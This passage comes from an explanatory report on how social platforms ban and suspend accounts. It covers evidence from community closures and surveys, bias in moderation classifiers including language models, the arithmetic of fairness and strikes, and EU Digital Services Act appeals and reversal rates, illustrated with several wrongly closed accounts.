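The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had closed their accounts or who thought the reason was wrong. Some could not download their content, and others said Meta had closed their new accounts too, because banned users may not open replacements. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the comments cannot be used to estimate what share of bans are mistaken. They are better evidence of how a mistaken ban affects someone's friendships, business and mental health.

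Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. Instead, it offered principles to the whole industry:

- Platforms should publish which violations lead to an immediate ban, which lead to gradual penalties, and at what thresholds.
- A banned user should still be able to see the reasons, including any part that software or a government request played.
- Platforms should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, and give people at high risk a dedicated way to report them.
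- Appeals should let users explain themselves in writing and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
- Companies should report how many accounts they close under each one-violation rule and how many under strike systems.

If platforms shared information about threats, incapacitation would be more effective, since the man with the bullseye could not continue on another platform. Errors would also be much more harmful. If five platforms act on one company's mistaken report, an innocent person could lose every account at once. Each platform should therefore examine the evidence itself. The Board wants platforms to share ways of telling credible threats from rhetoric.

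Meta had promised in January to implement whatever the Board decided, but the Board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. According to Particle News' *Oversight Board upholds Instagram ban and calls out failures*, Meta welcomed the decision and promised a review. Engadget thought it was unclear whether any substantial change would follow.

The Board has since taken a case at the other end of the range. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an Instagram account that Meta closed in February. Its profile picture showed leaders from Romania's fascist and authoritarian past, its name contained a racial slur, and its description included two lightning-strike emojis. According to Meta, the account had posted nothing else. Meta says it would have removed the same photograph from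 an ordinary post without closing the account, but argues that a profile picture shows what an account is for.

The owner, who did not appeal, had built almost nothing on the account and so lost little from the ban. The ban was probably also easy to evade. Removing the picture and requiring a new name and description would have dealt with everything the account displayed. A ban was necessary only if the profile was good evidence of what the owner would have posted next.

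### After Reddit closed 2,000 communities

Platforms rarely publish data on what people do after a ban, and a banned person has no later behaviour on the same platform to study. Researchers have learned more from closures of whole communities. On 29 June 2020 Reddit banned hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums, including the pro-Trump r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse.

*Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) followed regular members of 15 large communities that Reddit had closed. It compared their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the closure, with members of three mainstream communities as a baseline. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studied the same closures using nearly all the public comments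 posted on Reddit in 2020.

| | Cima and colleagues | Di Lizia and Shevchenko |
|---|---|---|
| Communities closed | 15 of the most popular | 112 with more than 100 daily users |
| Members studied | 16,540 regular members | About 189,000 who had commented there in early 2020 |
| Leaving Reddit | 15.6%, against about 2% in the baseline group | No more common than among other users |
| Language elsewhere on Reddit | 4.1% less toxic on average | About 20% fewer slurs |
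| Activity of those who stayed | Fell for many | The most involved members commented about 5–10% more |

The two language results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Cima and colleagues scored comments for toxicity with a model, and toxicity includes ordinary rudeness. Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted slurs from a list, which misses coded insults but is closer to what Reddit had forbidden. They also found the fall in slurs when they compared people commenting in the same discussion, so members had not merely moved to politer forums.

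The results on leaving Reddit are in conflict. One likely reason is that Cima and colleagues studied people who had commented in the closed communities every month, while the Warwick comparison also includes people who had commented there only once, and losing a community matters more to regulars. The comparison groups also differ, and regular members of three huge forums may be less likely than most users to leave Reddit. Anyone who switched to a new username would also look like someone who had left.

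Some people who stayed became much more hostile. Cima and colleagues found that 5% of them increased their toxicity score by more than 0.1, about 70% of the average score. Someone who rose from 0.3 to 0.41 would count, though their own score increased by only about 37%. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because one angry comment greatly affects the average of a person who posts only a few. But extreme changes were much rarer in the baseline group, so resentment at the closure is a plausible cause. Most of the users who became more hostile did not post more, which limited the damage.

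### Where people go next

Neither team could follow individual users to other platforms. Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative, saw no significant rise in membership linked to Reddit's closures. They know of one community, r/GenderCritical, that tried to rebuild on a separate site. However, an earlier study of migration by Horta Ribeiro and others included r/The_Donald. According to Cima and colleagues' summary of that study, people who moved to new platforms became far less active, but a group of them became much more toxic and radical.

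Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli found that politically polarised users who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a smaller rival, were less toxic on Gettr, probably because they met fewer opponents to argue with. Less toxic language doesn't necessarily mean less harm, since people can plan harm in polite language. A platform that closes an account can count the violations that stop on its own site, but it usually can't tell how many continue elsewhere.

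Evidence on banning individuals mainly concerns prominent people. Jhaver and three co-authors studied three influencers whom Twitter had banned. They found that the influencers received less attention and their fans became less toxic overall, though some fans became more toxic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko also cite work by Thomas and Wahedi on Facebook's removal of the leaders of hate organisations, after which the leaders' audiences saw and produced less hateful content. These findings support the Board's emphasis on the 70,000 followers. They provide little evidence about banning someone with 50 followers, because hardly anyone will notice that person's absence.

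The Reddit results provide even less evidence about such bans, because closing a community is different from banning its members. Members lost a meeting place but kept their usernames, past comments and other communities, so the closure incapacitated the group but left each person free to behave differently. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that, even before the closure, members used far fewer slurs outside the closed communities, so much of the abuse evidently depended on where they were posting. Banning all the members would have excluded many people who could already behave acceptably elsewhere on Reddit, while closing the communities reduced their abuse without excluding them.

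### Living under the threat of a ban

The threat of a ban can also affect people who are never banned. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm argues that platforms punish users by keeping them under a constant threat of banishment. He compares this to France's former practice of shipping convicts to Guiana and examines his own experiences on three services.

In October 2021, he tweeted that he looked forward to oil company chief executives facing capital punishment for genocide, because he was angry about the companies' lobbying against climate legislation. Within seconds Twitter removed the tweet and locked his account. To get back in, he had to admit that he had broken the rules by clicking a button that deleted the tweet, which was already hidden from everyone else. In July 2022 he asked DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis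 Bacon. He received a warning that the request might break the rules and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension, but it didn't name a rule. In March 2024 Pinterest removed five fetish-themed pictures from a collection he had kept for years, and warned that he could lose his account without saying how many more violations it would take.

Grimm judges these episodes by whether each platform gave him a voice, left him free to act, respected his dignity, and was neutral and trustworthy. Whether or not the tweet deserved removal, Grimm learned nothing from the DALL·E 2 warning except to avoid anything remotely similar. Such warnings burden people who obey the rules, because they give up lawful posts and pictures to stay safe.

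His evidence, though, is limited to one person's experiences, none of which ended in a permanent ban, and he acknowledges that they do not support statistical conclusions. Calling every threat a punishment is also too broad, since any enforceable rule threatens those who might break it. The burden of a threat depends on how much a user could lose and how easily they can tell what is forbidden. A clear rule against putting a bullseye on someone's face, for example, burdens almost no one.

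Targets of abuse face a different threat, which they cannot avoid by following the rules. In research on women journalists that the Oversight Board cites, 30% of those surveyed censored themselves because of online attacks and 20% withdrew from all online interaction. In a more recent survey, over 40% reported offline harm linked to attacks that began online. If Meta stopped threatening bans for death threats, some users would no longer have a mild worry about being banned, but these women would still have a much worse worry about being attacked.

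Platforms could address most of Grimm's complaints without doing that. OpenAI could have named the rule and offered another attempt, and Pinterest could have published its limit. Threatening a ban in every notice also weakens marginal deterrence, because a user who gets the same warning for a painting of a pope and for a death threat can't tell which the platform takes more seriously.

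## Unequal error rates and unequal burdens

A platform can apply one set of penalties to everyone and still penalise some groups far more than others. Suppose it bans fans of Rovers, an invented football club, twice as often as fans of their rivals, City. People who object could have any of three complaints in mind:

- **Unequal errors:** the software mistakes Rovers chants for threats, so it penalises more innocent Rovers fans.
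- **Unequal violation rates:** the software is equally accurate for both clubs, but Rovers fans post more threats.
- **Unequal burdens:** a ban costs Rovers fans more, because they organise their travel to matches on the platform.

Retraining the software would help with the misread chants, but it would not change how many real threats Rovers fans post or how much a ban harms them. The platform can't tell from the number of bans alone which of these problems it has.

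### Similar gaps with different causes

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults, with extra recruitment from minority groups. They asked respondents whether a platform had taken down their posts or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Of transgender respondents, 46% had lost posts and 19% had lost an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender respondents. Conservatives also reported more removals than moderates (34% compared with 25% for posts, and 21% compared with 10% for accounts). Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to have lost an account (16% compared with 10%), but there was no clear difference for posts.

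The researchers then asked 207 people from these three groups what the platforms had removed. The table gives the share of each group who described each of three kinds of post.

| Removed post | Conservative | Transgender | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Removed as "adult" although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| About racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

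Unequal error rates therefore seem to explain much of the gap for transgender users, while unequal violation rates seem to explain much of the gap for conservatives. Neither explanation applies to everyone in a group. Among Black respondents, 11% described adult content that did break the rules, and the same share described posts about racism.

The survey cannot measure error rates because it left out removals that people accepted, and the researchers had to rely on the author's description of a post to judge whether it broke the rules. They also acknowledge that they are all politically liberal, which matters when they decide what counts as misinformation.

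Platforms have better data, but they don't always want to know whether their systems are biased. Haimson and colleagues cite a report that Facebook's own researchers studied a system proposed for Instagram in 2019 and found that it was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. Their superiors stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The difference could have come from unequal error rates, unequal violation rates or both.

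### African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "she ready" is a correct sentence. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that people who labelled posts for several widely used datasets tended to rate tweets with features of this dialect as more toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American.

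Re-labelling removed posts to measure precision won't reveal these mistakes if the reviewers misread the posts too.

Language models can also rate African American English as more toxic than standard American English, even though they learn from far more text than these datasets contain. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 20 messages in both dialects, with the same meaning, and had each model label every version as toxic or not. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often. The average gap was nine percentage points, or about two messages in 20.

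The 2019 and 2026 tests show that the gap had not closed, but they used different measures, so they can't show how much it has narrowed. Törnberg also used constructed messages and asked about toxicity in general, not a particular platform's rule. Newer models may do better.

Törnberg's other results suggest that a platform that tests its moderator only by swapping names could miss the much larger effect of dialect. When he put names associated with Black Americans into short biographies, the models called the person aggressive only about one percentage point more often than with white names. All 19 models rated people with the Black names as more employable, but rated people who wrote in African American English as less employable. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, the kind that appears when they swap names.

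### Posts about particular groups

A moderator can also make more mistakes about some subjects than others, regardless of who is writing. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one dataset, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although half were harmless. Across all the groups in that dataset, it wrongly flagged 39% of harmless texts, compared with 6% for OpenAI's service and 1% for Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. But Perspective's rate was low partly because it flagged very little, and it missed 75% of the toxic texts.

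By September 2026, merely naming a group seems to have caused far fewer wrongful flags. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models from Chinese developers on 421 sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. One model at first appeared biased because it wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical apart from the group named, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the model's mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often affectionately.

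Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight models 300 posts containing one of three slurs, which members of the affected communities had already classified as reclaimed or hostile. The models matched those classifications only slightly more often than chance. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly all did slightly worse than chance. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most of the eight models were old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

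Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and hostile use improved some of them and made others worse. When the researchers told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, it became more lenient towards reclaimed slurs but also, to a lesser degree, towards hostile ones. Part of the difficulty is that the community members judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a platform often doesn't know. It could ask users for their race or sexuality, but many would reasonably refuse.

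Errors can also leave one group with less protection. Two of the models that Wang and Song tested missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For example, one classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but treated the same sentence about women as personal dislike. Telling the models that sex was a protected characteristic made no clear difference. In 2021, researchers had found a similar gap in older classifiers. If a platform relied on such a model, a man who harassed women would get a lighter penalty than someone who used the same words about another group, which would violate parity.

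One of the four models also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. The error rate was about the same whichever group the quoted speech attacked. But people who receive more abuse have more of it to quote, so even with equal error rates, most of the wrongly flagged posts can come from targets of abuse.

### Users who write in other languages

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022 and labelled by native speakers. No automated system tested, including GPT-5.1, could find most of the hate speech without also flagging a great many other tweets. Performance was especially poor in the non-European languages, and it was worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has more resources.

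People who write in a poorly served language can therefore face more wrongful penalties and more abuse that stays up. Human reviewers could correct this, but the researchers estimated that while about 1,000 reviewers could prevent much of the exposure to hate in German, Arabic would need at least ten times as many. They found no clear difference between languages in what Twitter had actually removed, though their sample was too small to reliably detect differences below about 18 points.

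According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), someone who switches between Hindi and English in one sentence is even harder to assess, because most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

### Politically unequal suspensions

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues published the best-known study of unequal violation rates in *Nature* in October 2024. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises it. The researchers randomly chose 9,000 Twitter users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

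The researchers tested whether a neutral rule against misinformation could produce such a gap by counting each person's links to unreliable news sites in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites. Since conservatives might not trust fact-checkers, the study also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

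A rule that ignores politics could still lead to unequal suspensions if some users share more unreliable links than others. Suppose a platform has a 1% chance of suspending a user for each unreliable link, whatever the user's politics. A user who shares five links has a 4.9% chance of suspension, and one who shares 20 has an 18.2% chance. These numbers are invented to resemble the real ones, so they show only that a neutral rule could produce a gap of this size.

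The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot show that Twitter's enforcement was neutral. It did not establish why Twitter suspended any particular person, and the period included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after which platforms suspended many people for reasons other than sharing bad links. A stronger test would compare Trump and Biden supporters who had posted the same things. The 9,000 users also do not represent Americans in general.

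Later evidence supports a difference in behaviour, at least for misleading posts. On X (formerly Twitter), users can propose corrections to each other's posts through Community Notes, which relies on agreement among contributors rather than on the company's staff. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found the same imbalance there.

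Even if a platform enforced its rules with perfect consistency, the rules themselves might not be neutral. Cunningham (2023) collected about 200 suspensions of prominent people and found that most of the recent ones were made under policies that did not exist before 2018, such as rules on Covid misinformation. The eight suspended federal politicians in his data were all Republicans. He thinks the main reason is that Republicans broke the rules more, and says he knows of no Democrat who broke one of them and escaped suspension. A Republican could accept all of that and still argue that the platforms wrote rules against the things Republicans say. To answer that objection, platforms would have to defend each rule by the harm it prevents, because counting suspensions cannot show whether the rules are neutral.

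### Equal error rates or equal precision

When violation rates differ, a platform has to decide what it means to treat two groups equally. Suppose 2% of comments by Rovers fans are threats, compared with 1% for City fans, and the software catches 90% of the threats from both. The software could wrongly flag the same share of innocent comments in each group or have the same precision for each group, but not both.

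| Per 10,000 comments | City fans | Rovers fans |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 90 | 180 |
| **With equal error rates** | | |
| Innocent comments flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 90% | 95% |
| **With equal precision** | | |
| Innocent comments flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |

Let *v* be the share of comments that break the rule, *p* the share of violations the software catches, *q* the share of innocent comments it flags, and *a* its precision. Correct flags make up *p* × *v* of all comments and mistaken ones *q* × (1 − *v*), so

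*a* = *p* × *v* / (*p* × *v* + *q* × (1 − *v*))

which rearranges to

*q* = *p* × *v* / (1 − *v*) × (1 − *a*) / *a*

If *p* and *a* are the same for both groups but *v* differs, *q* must differ too, unless the software makes no false accusations or catches nothing. Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in a 2017 paper on tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

Both groups have a reasonable complaint. If error rates are equal, one in 10 accusations against City fans is false, compared with one in 20 against Rovers fans. If precision is equal, a Rovers fan who has never threatened anyone is twice as likely as an innocent City fan to get a penalty, because of what other Rovers fans do. For penalties, the Rovers fan's complaint seems stronger, since obeying the rules should protect people equally well.

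But meeting that complaint could require a higher threshold for Rovers fans. The software would then remove a City fan's comment but leave up a Rovers fan's comment with the same score, and people whom Rovers fans threaten would get less protection. Many users would call that discrimination, and in some places a court might agree.

Greater accuracy makes the choice less important. If precision rose to 99% for both groups, innocent Rovers fans would still be twice as likely as innocent City fans to be wrongly flagged, but this would affect only about two in every 10,000 comments by innocent Rovers fans. All these calculations assume the platform knows the true violation rates. If its reviewers misread Rovers chants as threats, it will overestimate how many threats Rovers fans post and may then treat its own errors as proof of their behaviour.

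### How strikes magnify the gap

A doubled risk of a false strike can lead to far more than double the risk of a heavy penalty. With equal precision in the Rovers example, the software wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent comments by City fans and 0.2% of those by Rovers fans. Innocent people who write 3,000 comments a year should then expect three false strikes if they support City and six if they support Rovers. If errors are independent, their chances of reaching different thresholds within the year are:

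| Threshold | City fan | Rovers fan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 strikes | 58% | 94% | 1.6 |
| 7 strikes | 3.4% | 39% | 12 |
| 10 strikes | 0.1% | 8.4% | 76 |

At seven strikes, where Facebook stops people from posting, the innocent Rovers fan is about 12 times as likely to be blocked as the other person. Raising the threshold to ten makes both much less likely to be blocked but increases the ratio to 76. A platform that judged fairness only by the ratio would reject a change that greatly helps Rovers fans, so it should also consider the size of the risks.

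Real violations add up in the same way. If Rovers fans break a rule twice as often as City fans, they can easily receive 12 times as many posting blocks even if the software makes no errors. A large gap in heavy penalties is therefore poor evidence of either a large bias or a large difference in behaviour. Platforms should compare groups at the first strike, before escalating penalties multiply the difference.

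Human review reduces the gap only if reviewers understand both groups. Suppose reviewers check every strike and reverse half of the false ones against City fans but only a quarter of those against Rovers fans, because they don't know the Rovers chants. The City fan's chance of reaching seven strikes falls from 3.4% to 0.09%, and the Rovers fan's from 39% to 17%. Both benefit, but the Rovers fan is now about 180 times as likely to be blocked. Unequal access to appeals would widen the gap in the same way.

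### When the same suspension costs more

Suppose a platform suspends two users for seven days for posting the same insult. One uses the account to look at friends' holiday photos. The other earns €3,000 a month from videos and loses about €700. The influencer in the Bamberg case, who said his three channels earned €90,000 a month, would lose about €21,000 over the same seven days.

Some countries deal with a similar problem by scaling criminal fines to income. In Germany, a judge sets a number of daily units based on the offence, then sets the value of each unit, usually at the offender's net income for one day. For an offence worth 20 units, someone who takes home €1,500 a month pays €1,000, and someone who takes home €6,000 pays €4,000. Both get the same number of units, so the sentence still shows that their offences were equally serious.

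There is a good case for treating suspensions similarly. A week's suspension is harsher for a video maker who loses income than for someone who can't post holiday photos, so equal suspensions can violate parity. The deterrence formula also measures a penalty by what the user loses, so a shorter suspension could deter the video maker just as well.

Income-based fines are larger for people with more money, but income-based suspensions would be shorter for the people who earn most from the platform. A celebrity might be suspended for a day for an insult that would get a fan suspended for a week. The celebrity's insult would probably reach more people, and may bring in views and money, which would make it harder to deter. A shorter suspension also gives the target less protection, however much the offender earns. The platform would also have to find out what users earn elsewhere, or believe what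 they claimed.

Income is an incomplete measure of how much someone depends on a platform. Haimson and colleagues cite research on transgender people who rely on online spaces for community and support. Someone whose only supportive friends are on one platform may lose more from a week's suspension than a well-paid video maker with savings, but an income scale would not show this. If that person also belongs to a group with twice the usual rate of false strikes, the two disadvantages multiply.

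Platforms can avoid some of this by keeping the length of a suspension the same and changing what it covers. A video maker who insults someone could be barred from posting or commenting for seven days while their old videos stay online and keep earning money. That protects the target from new insults just as well, and customers who have already paid could still get a reply. When the violation itself made money, as with a video promoting a fake cure, the platform can withhold those earnings, which scales the penalty without requiring anyone to disclose their income.

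As with bans on long-established accounts, a heavy potential loss is mainly a reason to check the evidence before imposing a penalty. Checking first spares an innocent video maker the whole loss without giving a guilty one a lighter penalty for being successful.

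## Appeals and the reversal of penalties

Even careful checks miss some mistakes, so some users are wrongly penalised and have to appeal to get the penalty reversed. Appeals help more when reversals come sooner and more of these users get one.

Suppose a platform wrongly suspends one user for seven days and wrongly bans another. It reverses the suspension at the end of day six and the ban after 30 days. With the invented values used earlier, a wrongful suspension does 6 units of harm, or about 0.86 a day, and a wrongful ban does 90. If every day without an account is equally bad, the results are:

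| | Harm with no appeal | Harm before the reversal | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day suspension, reversed after six days | 6 | 5.1 | 14% |
| Permanent ban, reversed after 30 days | 90 | 25.7 | 71% |

The appeal barely helped the suspended user, though it should also have removed his strike. It spared the banned user most of the harm, but she still lost five times as much as the suspended user did. An appeal against a short suspension has to succeed within hours to be of much use.

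Appeals against bans need to be fast, and more reliable than appeals against temporary suspensions. Suppose a platform wants wrongly banned users to lose no more, on average, than users wrongly suspended for a week. It could meet this goal by restoring every wrongly banned account after seven days. But if it never restores one in 20, those failures alone add 4.5 units to the average loss, and it would have to restore the other 19 within about two days.

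An appeals process that few people use also does little to justify a ban. Without appeals, a ban was better than doing nothing when confidence exceeded 90%. If every innocent user appealed and won after 30 days, the harm of a wrongful ban would fall to about 26 units and the threshold to 26/36, or 72%. If only one in five appealed and 90% of those won, the average harm would still be about 78 units and the threshold would be 89%. Even a platform with excellent appeals should hesitate to use the lower threshold, because it would make innocent users do more of the platform's checking.

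### Reasons, complaints and outside review in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*) lets users find out why a platform penalised them, complain to the platform and take the dispute to an outside body.

Article 17 requires a statement of reasons whenever a platform removes or demotes a post, withholds money, or suspends or closes an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must reach the user no later than the restriction takes effect, and must give:

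- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means in making the decision or finding the content
- the law or term at issue, and why the platform thinks the content breaks it
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The duty does not cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, or users whose contact details the platform doesn't have. The list does not expressly require a platform to explain why it suspended a user for a month rather than a day.

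Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the post broke no rule, or if the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). A user can therefore admit the violation and dispute only the penalty.

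Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act does not specify how much a person must do. A reviewer who reads the post, the user's explanation and the software's proposal is clearly taking part in the decision. Someone who approves 2,000 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day spends about 14 seconds on each, and it is doubtful whether that is meaningful supervision.

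Under Article 21, users can go to any certified out-of-court dispute settlement body without first complaining to the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes, and charges the user little or nothing. Platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to follow the decision, and users can still sue. Micro and small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from Article 17.

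Meta's appeals have fallen short of this model. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). People who appealed could not explain why they disagreed or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding. Within four months, Meta must add a text box to its appeals and accept up to three files with each. That should be enough to dispute a decision about one post, but not a ban based on ten strikes.

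The German journalist Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the improvements superficial because they don't solve the problem of unjustified account closures. In October she had reported that Meta was closing the accounts of organisations and individuals without a clear reason (Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*). People who don't know what they are supposed to have done can make only limited use of a text box.

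### What reversal rates measure

Users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies side with users more often. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which may be the busiest of these bodies, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives the latest overall results, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down the results for an earlier, overlapping year.

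User Rights, a Berlin body, reports even higher rates. Eder, Russo and colleagues compare these with other bodies' rates in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. They work for User Rights or for Tremau, a company that sells moderation services, so they have an interest in the system's success.

| Who decided, and when | What users disputed | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, two years to February 2026 | All kinds of decision | 30% |
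| Outside bodies, first half of 2025 | Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Removed posts | 52% |
| The same | Suspended accounts | 35% |
| The same | Posts left up after a report | 63% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025 to September 2026 | All kinds of decision | 74% |
| User Rights, 2025 | All kinds of decision | 72% after legal review, 84% of all concluded cases |

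The Appeals Centre's percentages cover only cases in which it could review the content. In the year to March 2026, nearly three-quarters of those cases concerned posts that a platform had left up, so the overall rate of 59% mostly reflects too little enforcement. The 35% rate for suspended accounts is more relevant to penalties, but it is based on fewer than 150 decisions.

Much of the later rise from 59% to 74% could come from a change in what people complain about, so it doesn't prove that moderation got worse either. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes between April and September 2026, and the Appeals Centre had earlier overturned 80% of decisions to leave suspected scams up.

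Default decisions distort the totals much more. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without seeing it. In the year to March 2026, it made 7,378 default decisions. In the cases it reviewed, it upheld the platform's decision 1,193 times and overturned it 1,714 times. Users therefore won 59% of reviewed cases and 88% of all cases. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre reported some improvement by November, but Google had supplied only two of more than 850 items over the preceding year.

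A user who wins by default has not been found innocent and may not get the account back. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of those against Meta. The Appeals Centre's decisions took 65 days on average, far longer than a seven-day suspension lasts. A late win can still remove a strike, as it did for a TikTok user in Romania whose post turned out not to be hate speech.

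Outside bodies are also badly placed to judge whether a ban was proportionate. The Appeals Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to a suspension. It can therefore judge more easily whether that post broke a rule than whether the user's whole record justified closing the account. The Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, although some of the most damaging mistakes involve both.

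Even if every appeal got a full review, the reversal rate would differ from the share of penalties that are mistaken. Suppose a platform imposes 1,000 penalties and 100 of them are wrong:

| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of innocent users and 5% of guilty ones | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| 10% of both | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10% of innocent users and 20% of guilty ones | 190 | 10 | 5% |
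| 50% of innocent users and 5% of guilty ones, but reviewers miss four mistakes in five | 95 | 10 | 11% |

The error rate is 10% in every row. In the last row, the reversal rate is low because the appeals are bad, so a platform should not present a low reversal rate as proof of accurate moderation.

The real figures are compatible with innocent users appealing much more often than guilty ones. If one penalty in ten is wrong, roughly Meta's own estimate for removed posts, and reviewers always decide correctly, innocent users would have to appeal about four times as often to produce a reversal rate of 30%.

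Most people never appeal to an outside body. The Appeals Centre received about 14,000 requests concerning suspended accounts between June 2025 and March 2026. The EU's public database recorded more than 10 million account closures a month in late 2025, so at that rate fewer than one closure in 7,000 led to a request. Spammers with thousands of fake accounts had no reason to complain, but some users had no way to. McConnell writes for the Oversight Board in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users are often unable to appeal after Meta disables an account. The reversal rate leaves out any mistakes in those cases.

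### Two closed accounts

In March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta was about to delete the Facebook and Instagram accounts through which she and her husband teach English. The accounts had nearly a million followers. The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026) made the case public in July. According to Notebookcheck, Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception but never identified the post. She appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later. "You cannot request another review of this decision," it told her, Constantin reports.

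After the newspaper asked Meta about Hanson's account and four others, the company restored hers and apologised. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, Meta found that it had closed two of the five accounts by mistake, including Hanson's, and one for good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two and used them to break child-safety rules, so Meta considered those closures correct but returned the accounts to their owners.

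Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that older AI tools had closed all five accounts and that the company's new ones make fewer mistakes than people do. His reply is fair in that five accounts chosen by journalists can't show that the new models are worse, but it doesn't explain why Hanson's appeal failed. Meta had said that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. If a person reviewed hers, that person upheld a closure that Meta later called a mistake. If nobody did, the refusal is hard to reconcile with Article 20, which applies because the Hansons live in Portugal. They could also have gone to an outside body, whatever the reply to her appeal said about further reviews.

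Jasmine Ault, who lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile on 24 September, lives in Toronto and has none of these rights. She told The Canadian Press (*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026) that she could reach only AI chatbots, which could not resolve the problem. She also could not tell her contacts that she hadn't blocked them.

SmarterArticles, retelling a CBC News report, adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and barred her from making another. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had reached a limit on support requests.

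Nobody outside Meta knows whether it was wrong to close Ault's account. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack it, because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the closure. Her case is good evidence that the procedure failed, but not that the decision was wrong. Hanson got an answer in a week and Ault in a few minutes, but neither answer dealt with the evidence.

### Can an AI hear an appeal?

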